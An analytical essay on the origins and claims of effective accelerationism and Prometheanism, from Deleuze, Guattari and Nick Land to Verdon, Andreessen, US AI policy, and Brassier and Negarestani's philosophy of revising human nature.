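# Effective accelerationism and Prometheanism: two rival ideas of technological progress

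## Where effective accelerationism and Prometheanism came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, to go faster and without restriction, and they campaign with memes, wealthy backers and policy demands. Prometheanism is the philosophical view that there is no predetermined limit to how people may transform themselves and their world. Ray Brassier and a few others argued for it in the 2010s, mostly in essays and anthologies. Both descend from a strand of French philosophy of the early 1970s, by way of a small group at an English university, and they inherited some of the same vocabulary.

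### Further into the market

In 1972 the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus*, a book that came out of the failed French revolt of May 1968. In it they ask what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether it might be better to go further in the direction the market was already moving and, in a phrase they borrowed from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Later writers have built a great deal on this passage, though it is only a few lines long and half of it consists of questions.

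Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism gave its opponents a reason to want more of it. They saw desire as a productive flow with no purpose of its own, which each society organises by custom, so that food is for sustenance and sex is for marriage. In their view, capitalism dissolves such customs faster than any earlier system, because it has no fixed code to defend and can sell almost anything. They called this loosening "deterritorialization". But they also thought capitalism restricts again whatever it has loosened, so food and sex are freed from custom but become commodities. The market therefore keeps moving towards a world without fixed forms and never reaches it. A revolutionary who accepted this account could hope to push the loosening past the point where the market can reverse it.

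Marx had expressed a similar thought in an 1848 speech, saying that he favoured free trade because it broke up old nations, sharpened class conflict and so hastened the revolution. Marx was confident that the process led beyond capitalism, while Deleuze and Guattari were rather less confident.

Nick Land gave up on that destination. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, and in the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students who studied French theory alongside William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the *Terminator* films and jungle music. Deleuze and Guattari had argued that capitalism dissolves things and also ties them down again. Land kept only the first half of their account. That left a self-reinforcing process in which commerce and industry drive each other on, with nothing inside the system to stop it.

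Land also came to treat capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence. The idea had a precedent in the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets process information because prices combine the little that each person knows into signals that strangers can use to coordinate. Hayek saw these signals as a way to help people get what they wanted, but Land expected the process to outgrow people altogether. It would end in a "technocapital singularity", where technocapital means markets and technology seen as one process that feeds its own growth. The machine intelligence that emerged would surpass humanity and do away with it. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in the essay "Meltdown", and he did not mean it as a warning. Land left Warwick, the collective drifted into the occult, and by the early 2000s it had dissolved.

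### A critic's word and its two heirs

Benjamin Noys later coined the term "accelerationism" as a critic of the ideas it described, as he recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025). He introduced it in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, where he applied it to Deleuze and Guattari and to other French writers of the 1970s who had hoped to go along with the forces of capitalism until those forces destabilised it. He called Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". The novelist Roger Zelazny had used the word in *Lord of Light* (1967), but without this meaning.

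Some of the people the word "accelerationism" was meant to embarrass adopted it. In the 2025 essay, Noys defines accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought to break through to a postcapitalist future. This definition fits the left-wing writers of the 2010s but leaves out Land, who did not want a postcapitalist future. That suggests how broadly the word has come to be used.

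Two camps formed during that decade. Land, by then in Shanghai, joined the neoreactionary movement, a group of mostly online writers who reject democracy and equality. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he proposed that states be run like companies, each under a chief executive. This followed from his existing belief that elections and redistribution slow capitalism down, since a ruler who never faces voters can let it run. The bank bailouts of 2008 may have pushed him toward this view by showing that governments could slow capitalism more than he had supposed. He had also come to admire Deng Xiaoping's China and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore.

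The other camp, left accelerationism, wanted to free technology from capitalism and use it for collective ends. Its founding text was "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", published by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in 2013. They argued that capitalism had once driven technology forward but now held it back. They also criticised the left for retreating into "folk politics", meaning local projects and direct action, which they thought could never reach an opponent as large and abstract as global capital. The Occupy protests, which followed the financial crisis, had disappointed them for this reason. They proposed to take over the infrastructure that capitalism had built and put it to new uses, and pointed to Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy with computers. Their later book *Inventing the Future* called for automation, shorter working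 hours and a universal basic income. They dropped the word "accelerationism" from the book because too many readers took it to mean making capitalism worse until people revolted.

Land thought left accelerationism was confused. In a 2017 interview with *The Guardian*, he called the idea that self-propelling technology can be separated from capitalism "a deep theoretical error". If he was right, left accelerationism could not work, because removing the market would stop the acceleration. But if people could have the technology without capitalism, Land's own reason for submitting to the market would disappear.

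Prometheanism entered accelerationism through its left wing. Srnicek and Williams had called in the manifesto for "a Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment". The following year, Maya B. Kronic and Armen Avanessian reprinted the manifesto in *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*, together with Brassier's essay "Prometheanism and its Critics", which defends remaking human nature against the charge that doing so oversteps a natural boundary. These philosophers reject what they call the given, meaning whatever people take to be fixed by nature, God or tradition and therefore closed to human revision. Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale developed a related position, inhumanism, which holds that what matters in humanity is reason, and that reason may revise or outgrow the human species.

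Like Land, the Prometheans were willing to imagine a future beyond human beings as they now exist, but they wanted to use reason to guide it, whereas Land left that to capital.

### Other things called Promethean

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to mortals, and Zeus has him chained to a rock as punishment. People with opposite views of technology have found the story useful because it contains both a gift and a punishment.

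The political theorist John Dryzek popularised a second sense of Prometheanism in *The Politics of the Earth* (1997). His Prometheans see the Earth as a stock of resources whose value depends on human needs, and they expect human ingenuity to overcome scarcity and pollution. Someone could believe all this and still think that human nature is fixed or that it is wrong to tamper with the human body. Brassier's view doesn't include a prediction about whether copper or fresh water will run short.

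From the 1950s, the German philosopher Günther Anders gave something close to a warning about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. His extreme case was the atomic bomb. Engineers could build it and a crew could drop it, but nobody could picture or feel the deaths of a whole city in proportion to the act. Anders's two-volume work on the subject, *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* in translation, began to appear in 1956.

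Neo-Nazi and white-supremacist groups also use the word "accelerationism" for their plan to bring about society's collapse through violence, which is different from any of the positions described here.

### The newsletter of May 2022

By the early 2020s left accelerationism had faded, and an unexpected group revived the word. The earliest known trace of effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a May 2022 newsletter by four authors using the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, a play on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova recounts that "Beff Jezos" announced the movement on Twitter that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Many of the first people to reply asked what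 e/acc was. The authorship is also a little unclear, because *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a fuller statement published in Jezos's own newsletter that July, directs readers to an "original post" by someone called Swarthy.

That statement clearly draws on Land. It describes capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds resources and uses them to grow civilisation, and a note at the end acknowledges that Land had emphasised the same idea. It presents a "technocapital singularity" as something to look forward to, and disclaims any special loyalty to biology as the carrier of mind. But while Land had written about the dissolution of humanity, the statement promises a larger and smarter civilisation that would spread to the stars. It bases this promise on thermodynamics and mentions Land only in the note. Noys argues that e/acc reverses Gibson's fiction by treating corporations that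 come alive as the promise of a radically new future rather than a nightmare. Land has since expressed support for the movement.

The other half of the name refers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Some of its members, known as longtermists, give great weight to future people, so they worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them think artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could pose such a risk if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. They therefore ask AI companies to proceed carefully and governments to regulate those companies.

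The founders of e/acc took the opposite view, that stagnation is the greater danger. Asparouhova calls the name a jab at effective altruism, and RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) also presents the movement as a response to it. Their disagreement with effective altruism was narrower than the name suggests. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* names effective altruism's "anti-AGI factions" as its opponents, and does not object to charity or to measuring what charity achieves.

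When the newsletter appeared, at most a few thousand people were having these arguments. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the audience grew. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The accelerationists now had public warnings to argue against, some of them from inside the companies they admired.

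That explains the movement's opposition to AI safety better than it explains its popularity. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova notes that many who adopted the label had no connection with AI. She attributes its appeal to the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s, which left people in the industry looking for a reason to be proud of it again. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which reached far more readers than the founders had. The columnist Ezra Klein replied that month that contempt for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*,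 Molly White says that episode brought the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, much as the rise and fall of the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried had introduced the public to effective altruism.

In *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, published by Forbes on 1 December 2023, Emily Baker-White (2023) identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. A voice analysis by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match, and Forbes defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest. Verdon's training helps to explain why the founding documents draw so heavily on the language of physics. Readers of the pseudonymous account could not have known that his company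 gave him a commercial stake in fewer restrictions on AI, though this does not make his arguments any better or worse. He told Baker-White that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

Noys treats e/acc as proof that right-wing accelerationism outlived the left-wing version. Early followers might have objected, since they split about evenly between left and right in a Twitter poll about their politics, though an informal poll of a small online group is weak evidence. By 2026, RealClearBooks described the movement's supporters as Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, and its programme as deregulation of the technology industry, especially of AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

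## What effective accelerationism claims

Effective accelerationism has no membership or official creed, so readers have to piece together its doctrine from a few texts. Verdon and his anonymous co-author bayeslord published the most systematic one, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022, as a list of what they called quickly assembled points. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* is the fullest record of Verdon's views under his own name. The interview took place in December 2023, a few weeks after Forbes identified him. Two months before the interview, Andreessen (2023) made much of the same case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in about 5,000 words.

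Neither man sets the case out as a formal argument, but most of what they say fits into one:

1. Nature favours ever greater energy use and intelligence, and people should side with it.
2. Technocapital cannot be stopped.
3. Markets and competition steer technology better than governments do.
4. Faster progress is better, and stagnation is a greater danger than AI.

Therefore, nobody should slow or regulate AI.

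### Siding with the universe

Verdon contributed the first premise, drawing on the physicist Jeremy England. According to England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", matter driven by an outside energy source, such as sunlight, tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more of that energy. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. A living body does this much better than a rock of the same mass. Organisms that copy themselves do it better still, because there are more of them, so evolution becomes a special case of the same principle.

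The next step in the theory is intelligence, which lets an organism find new resources within its lifetime instead of waiting for natural selection. The theory began with molecules, but here it extends to the economy. In this account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation.

This half of the premise is descriptive, and Verdon also draws a prediction from it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically". Energy use could perhaps measure "grander", but "better" is a value judgement. So is the instruction to side with nature, which Verdon and bayeslord express as following the "will of the universe". A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrated the difficulty by imagining a doctor who declines to treat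 a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

Verdon also wants growth because he thinks life and consciousness are precious and have to expand to survive. Someone could agree with that without knowing any thermodynamics.

Fridman read out four of the movement's practical goals from an early Substack post: harness more energy, starting with nuclear fission; raise population and economic growth; create AGI; and develop transport to other planets and stars. The movement measures progress on energy with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, Type II as much as the Sun's whole output, and Type III as much as a galaxy's.

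### A machine nobody can stop

The second premise is a prediction, and it is the closest to Land's views. Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. He says they can either join the growth of civilisation or be left behind and "move back in the forest". Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine" and writes that the machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward".

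Verdon and Andreessen also talk as though somebody could stop technological progress quite easily. Verdon said on Fridman's podcast that "we almost lost OpenAI" when its board dismissed Altman, and that this would have done huge damage to AI. He thinks pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that people who believe in a worse future make it more likely. Andreessen calls for the deliberate propulsion of technology to make sure that the upward spiral continues forever, which would be unnecessary if the spiral could not end. His own example of nuclear power is stronger evidence that progress can be stopped. President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them, and Andreessen blames bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission".

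Verdon has a partial answer. When Fridman worried about reducing civilisation to an equation, Verdon replied that the claim is statistical and that "we're not on stiff rails". On this view, growth is only likely, and a few directors or a frightened public could still delay it for years. This makes his position consistent but much weaker than Land's.

### Why leave it to the market

The claim that markets steer better than governments is descriptive, so evidence could count for or against it. But whether it is true depends on what the steering is for. Verdon and bayeslord judge a system by how well it finds and uses resources for the growth of civilisation, and they give three main arguments that markets do this better than governments.

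One argument is that regulators have only simple models of a chaotic system and poor information about it. Verdon and bayeslord think even total surveillance would not help much, because any model that people can understand is too crude to control something so complex. They also appeal to Fisher's theorem in evolutionary biology, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Rules that make companies or technologies more alike would therefore slow adaptation. The remaining argument is that if a few people control everything, corrupting them corrupts the whole system. In the interview, Verdon drew a comparison with quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it.

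Andreessen relies on more familiar economics. He cites Hayek on the knowledge that prices carry, and argues that competition disciplines sellers while monopolies have no reason to care. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

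Verdon applied the premise to AI safety when Fridman read him four recommendations from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The recommendations were to give independent auditors access to AI laboratories, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, require safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and hold companies liable for harms they could have foreseen. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary, since companies would spend whatever it took to make products reliable enough to sell. He said auditing firms would appear without a law because customers would want proof of reliability. He expected buyers to select for obedient systems, much as people bred dogs from wolves.

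However, Verdon accepted that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. That requires legislators to write the rule and courts to enforce it, so he isn't against all law. He objects to requiring government permission in advance, and above all to a cartel of large AI companies and the state. He therefore demands a "separation of AI and state" and supports open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

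In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor says the two sides differ mainly over whether markets align AI by themselves. That seems right for Verdon, whose whole answer to the safety researchers depends on markets doing so.

### Grow or die

The last premise combines a value judgement that faster progress is better with a prediction about which danger is greater. Andreessen supports it by arguing that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. Without growth, he expects people to fight over what already exists until society collapses. Verdon agrees that people cooperate more when there is more to share.

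Andreessen applies this to AI, arguing that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and that delaying it would therefore let people die. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". He says nothing comparable about people whom AI might kill.

Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill all or most people, which AI researchers call "p(doom)". He argues that evolution has made people too ready to imagine frightening futures, and that small errors grow so quickly in a chaotic system that nobody can calculate the odds. He also doubts that AI could suddenly leap beyond human control once it reached human level. He has spent almost a decade using AI to engineer matter, and he says a machine would still need a great many costly experiments or simulations to learn how to manipulate the physical world.

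The danger he takes seriously is that a few companies and a government will monopolise AI and use it to rule everyone else, which he considers much more likely than a scenario from *The Terminator*. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can calculate such probabilities. He can fairly reply that history contains many tyrannies and no machine takeovers, but then he is estimating probabilities from past cases, so he has to let his opponents do the same.

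### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion does not depend on the first premise. Many investors think that growth makes people richer and healthier, that delay would cause deaths, and that regulators would do a bad job, and they can think all this without having heard of Jeremy England. If physicists refuted Verdon's account of life, these investors would have no reason to change their minds about AI policy.

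The conclusion also does not need the second premise, that nobody can stop technocapital. That premise may even count against it, because a campaign against regulation would then be wasted effort. A weaker claim is more useful to accelerationists, that a country or company that slows down will fall behind those that do not. Verdon also makes this claim when he says that slowing AI would serve the West's adversaries. But it assumes that rivals will carry on, and rivals can sometimes agree to slow down.

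The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which support different demands. Premise 4 supports the demand not to slow AI. On its own, it is compatible with government subsidies to speed up AI, or with safety rules that cause little delay. Premise 3 supports the demand not to regulate, but someone who accepted only that premise would have to accept a slowdown if customers and investors chose one. Even together, the two premises do not rule out every regulation, since a particular rule might prevent a serious harm while barely reducing growth.

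Readers can accept much of the case for effective accelerationism without accepting its conclusion. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with 84 percent of them, but he objected to accelerationism when it came to existential risk from AI.

### Civilisation or abundance

Verdon wants civilisation to grow, and to measure that growth by how much energy it uses. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, which can lead them to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp, or to approve of a person who scrolls through TikTok forever and feels good. He also rejects GDP as a measure, because the value of money changes. Energy is physical and, he says, hard to manipulate. But a civilisation could use more energy every year without making anyone better off.

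Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices. When something becomes cheaper, everyone who buys it in effect gets a raise. He wants energy and intelligence to become so cheap that all physical goods cost as little as pencils, and he wants many more people to enjoy them, at least 50 billion on Earth and then more on other planets. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who expected the machine to do away with humans, but Andreessen insists that it "works for us". Verdon's position is somewhere between theirs. The *Notes* disclaim any special loyalty to biological life, but he told Fridman that the most likely future is one in which people augment themselves with AI.

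Andreessen nonetheless wants energy use to grow enormously, as Verdon does. He proposes to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then multiply that by a thousand. Americans use roughly 9 kilowatts each, counting all energy and not just electricity. If eight billion people used a thousand times as much, they would use the equivalent of about 40 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a little under halfway to Verdon's first milestone on the Kardashev scale. The two men could therefore support building the same power stations for a very long time before they had to resolve their disagreement about the purpose of the energy.

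Effective altruists could support a fair number of them too. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places the two movements an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies, because their visions of the future are "more or less identical". It places AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased algorithms and worker exploitation, about three feet from both. Verdon partly agrees. He says both movements are trying to do good and disagree about what to measure, but he also accuses effective altruists of using good intentions as a cover for acquiring power.

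### How much of it is a joke

Verdon cultivated what he calls "meta-irony", where readers can't be sure whether a writer is serious. Accelerationists, for example, talk about thermodynamics as their god. Verdon told Fridman that the jokes were camouflage that let the movement grow, because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously. He also described Beff Jezos as a character who pushed Verdon's own thoughts somewhat further, although over time he had found it harder to tell the two apart.

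Critics who attack the "will of the universe" may therefore be told that it was only a joke, even though followers are free to take it literally. The safest evidence of what Verdon believes is what he repeats under his own name when pressed. By that standard he is serious about the physics, since he defended it for much of the interview.

The movement's opposition to all restraint is less certain. Verdon said on Fridman's podcast that the best balance between centralised and decentralised power "is always somewhere in the middle", and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because the other side had become too strong. He said he would probably argue for AI safety himself if nobody were working on it. On this account, "do not regulate" is closer to an opening position in a negotiation than to a fixed demand. He also called e/acc a thin framework that others may adapt, and gave defensive accelerationism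 (d/acc) as an example. D/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, aims to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than all technologies.

Andreessen writes without Verdon's jokes, but his position is not always clearer. He says he holds the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which takes people as they are, but soon afterwards he calls on techno-optimists to transform themselves and to make the forces of the unknown "bow before man". That phrase comes from a paraphrase of the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's 1909 Futurist Manifesto, with technology in place of poetry. Marinetti went on to co-write the Fascist Manifesto, and Andreessen includes him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Land and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Vice's *Major Tech Investor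 Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* treated the homage as sincere, but it may have been a provocation, and Andreessen gives readers no way to tell.

### In Washington

Andreessen had influence in Washington before the accelerationists had a friendly president. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, listened to him and would host him as a star guest at a forum on AI that October. The Biden administration was unpersuaded. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against what she called "effective acceleration" and said that "you can't break things when you are talking about AI".

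After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, connected the result with effective accelerationism. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, also welcomed the prospect of less red tape but did not use the term.

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Verdon had attacked in his interview, saying it would make everybody register their computer chips with the government. In fact, its reporting duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to very large computing clusters, so a student with a few graphics cards had nothing to report. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Trump turned to executive power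 instead, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

By September 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI systems were asking for a slower pace, and Trump refused. CBS News reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI even as leading executives urged caution. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Verdon had told Fridman that auditors would appear without compulsion, but he expected customers, not the White House, to bring them in.

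It is hard to show that e/acc caused any of this, because most of it served ordinary business interests anyway. Andreessen's firm had large investments in cryptocurrency and technology start-ups, and The New York Times attributed his move towards Trump partly to Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. In Citation Needed, Molly White calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses, and her case is strong, at least for the investors.

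When doctrine and interest conflict, the evidence is mixed on which one shapes policy. The federal government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which Verdon's separation of AI and state would have ruled out. Trump's refusal of a request from industry leaders in September 2026 fits the doctrine better, but rivalry with China or the wishes of other companies could explain it just as well. E/acc's most likely effect was to give people who already wanted less regulation a moral argument for it and make them less embarrassed to say so.

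The movement's name has spread less widely than its conclusion that AI should not be slowed. RealClearBooks was still writing about effective accelerationists in 2026, but politicians who oppose slowing AI rarely call themselves that. Andreessen used the word "accelerationism" in his manifesto but addressed it to "Techno-Optimists". His firm kept that name when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) on 1 January 2026.

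## What Prometheanism claims

Effective accelerationists argue mostly about how fast technology should develop and who may slow it down. The Prometheans began with a more basic question, whether people should treat any part of their own nature as off limits. Ray Brassier, a philosopher at the American University of Beirut, answered it in *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014), a roughly twenty-page essay in the anthology *#Accelerate*, edited by Kronic and Avanessian. He called the essay an incomplete sketch for a longer project. Much of it replies to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, so Dupuy's argument comes first.

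### The given and the made

In June 2002 the US National Science Foundation published a report on the possible effects of the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its contributors expected a "transformation of civilization", partly because engineers would be able to redesign human beings. Dupuy thought that human creative activity is good and bad at once, so research can't settle whether a technology is one or the other. In his view, most people who debated such plans had misunderstood the problem by assuming that it could.

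Dupuy drew his reasons from Martin Heidegger and Heidegger's former student Hannah Arendt. A horse has a nature, a set of properties that a scientist can list. Heidegger denied that human beings have a nature in this sense, because they live by projecting themselves into a future and deciding what to be. Arendt added that people live partly under conditions that come with life on Earth and partly under conditions that people have made, such as cities, which then shape everyone born into them. Dupuy concluded that people may reshape much of what shapes them, so long as they respect the "fragile equilibrium between the given and the made".

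Someone who engineers human nature upsets this balance by making what could previously only be given. Dupuy worried that people who want only to abolish pain, disease and death will lose the ability to make sense of them, which traditional cultures helped people do. He also thought that engineers who redesign people must first regard them as mechanisms, which have causes but no purposes. The better the engineers understand people in this way, the less they can say about what people ought to become. Dupuy compared this to a seesaw, on which people lose their special standing as they gain power over themselves.

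He also retold a version of the Jewish legend of the golem, a creature that a magician brings to life. The golem immediately tells the magician to unmake it, because he has brought disorder into creation.

### Brassier's answer

Brassier asks where the balance lies and how anyone would know that they had upset it. Dupuy had cited the social critic Ivan Illich, who held that health care should have limits because birth, suffering and death are permanent parts of the human condition. But the suffering that people have to accept has changed greatly. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and for centuries a sensible person would have thought it unavoidable, but vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. Brassier argues, about medicine in general, that anyone who calls suffering inevitable has to say how much and which kinds, and Illich's rule doesn't help with that.

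Brassier accepts that people have found meaning in illness and death, but he denies that meaning depends on them. Someone may learn patience during a long illness, but it doesn't follow that healthy people's lives are pointless.

The golem's complaint makes sense only if creation had a proper order for the magician to disturb. Dupuy never says what that order is. Brassier thinks the idea of such an order is left over from the belief that God arranged the world. He holds that the world "was not made: it is simply there", so people don't have to defer to its present arrangement, and the disorder they bring into it is no worse than the disorder already there. He therefore defines Prometheanism as the claim that there is "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to what people can achieve.

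These arguments work well against Illich and the golem, but less well against a secular version of Dupuy's warning. Human bodies and societies developed through long trial and error, and people who alter a part they don't understand may break something else. Brassier could accept that warning and keep his definition, because the warning weakens as knowledge improves and so sets no permanent limit. Dupuy would probably say this misses his point, since he doesn't think the problem is a lack of knowledge.

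A harder problem for Brassier is where people's purposes come from if people are mechanisms. He answers that reason is an activity with rules, and that rules can arise from physical patterns and still bind the people who follow them. A complete description of a pocket calculator's circuits doesn't change the fact that seven times eight is fifty-six. Similarly, describing a person as a mechanism wouldn't show that the person's reasons are bad. Brassier leaves the question of how rules arise from physical patterns for later work.

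### Freedom in a tie shop

Brassier credits this account of reason to Kant, but he also draws heavily on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars attacked what he called the myth of the given, the idea that some experiences justify beliefs independently of anything else a person knows. Many philosophers had wanted to use such experiences as a foundation for knowledge.

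Sellars imagines John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John holds up a tie and calls it green. A friend takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John learns to say that the tie looks green under the lamp but is blue. Sellars argues that even in daylight John couldn't know that a tie was green unless he also knew something about when to trust his eyes. A parrot could learn to squawk "green" at the right moment, but John can also defend what he says and take it back when someone gives him a good reason to. Sellars calls this placing a remark in the "logical space of reasons". He thinks scientists can question any claim this way, "though not all at once".

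The same idea applies to actions. Suppose the shop gives no refunds without a receipt. A vending machine gives no refunds either, but nobody can ask it why. John knows that the owner made the shop's rule to stop thieves from returning stolen ties. If a customer whose purchase he remembers comes in without a receipt, John can see that the reason for the rule doesn't cover this case, so he can make an exception or ask the owner to change the rule.

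For Brassier and other readers of Sellars, being free means acting on rules that one can justify, and revising them when the justification fails. This differs from having no constraints. Without rules, nothing a person did would count as right or mistaken. A smoker who has decided to quit but lights another cigarette isn't free in this sense, although nobody is constraining him. Brassier calls the view "autonomy without voluntarism" because he rejects the voluntarist belief that people can make a rule right just by choosing it.

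Arendt's given, which includes birth, bodies and death, differs from Sellars's, which is a supposed starting point for knowledge that nobody may question. Illich confused the two when he treated a biological fact as a rule about how to live, and Brassier points out the mistake. But even if we can revise any belief, we may not be able to change every fact. Physicists might one day revise their belief that nothing can travel faster than light, but that wouldn't change how fast anything can travel.

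### Reason without the animal

Reza Negarestani took this idea of freedom further in "The Labor of the Inhuman", which appears in the same anthology. He defines humanity by the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who commits to humanity therefore commits to following reasons where they lead, even if doing so changes what "human" means. A politician who declares all men equal, for example, has committed himself to more than he may realise, because others can ask why he leaves out women and slaves. Negarestani sees no reason for such revision to stop at the traditional picture of human beings. He says people should update any commitment that blocks further revision, or discard it if they can't.

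Negarestani also distinguishes freedom from liberation. A person who has escaped from slavery still has to build the abilities that make a free life possible, work that Negarestani calls the "continuous unlearning of slavery". His model for it is the engineer, who knows how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Reformers without that knowledge may change a system's structure but leave it working much as before, as when a government merges two ministries and the same officials keep making the same decisions. Negarestani admits that reason isn't a substitute for a political project, but he thinks every serious one needs it.

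In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) defines inhumanism by comparing it with critical posthumanism and transhumanism. Western thinkers traditionally described man as the rational animal. Critical posthumanists, such as Rosi Braidotti, keep the emphasis on the animal but give reason a smaller role, and they find agency in other animals, machines and even matter. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings while keeping many of the old humanist ideals. Wolfendale wants to keep reason and separate it from the animal. In his account, language and technology "formatted" one species so that it could reason, but reason does not have to remain tied to that species.

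He relies here on Kant's revision of Descartes. Descartes asked what kind of substance a mind is, whereas Kant asked what someone must be able to do to count as responsible for their beliefs. Responsibility is then a status, like citizenship, that doesn't depend on what a person is made of. A plant's roots can find water without picturing the soil, but a person can picture the problem and also ask whether it is worth solving.

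Wolfendale doesn't think people have an underlying true self. Discussing his essay collection *The Revenge of Reason* in 2026, he said that people have conflicting beliefs and desires but don't notice the conflict until they discover that they can't act on both, and that they construct themselves through how they respond. Brassier and Negarestani wrote the foreword, so the three clearly regard this as a shared project.

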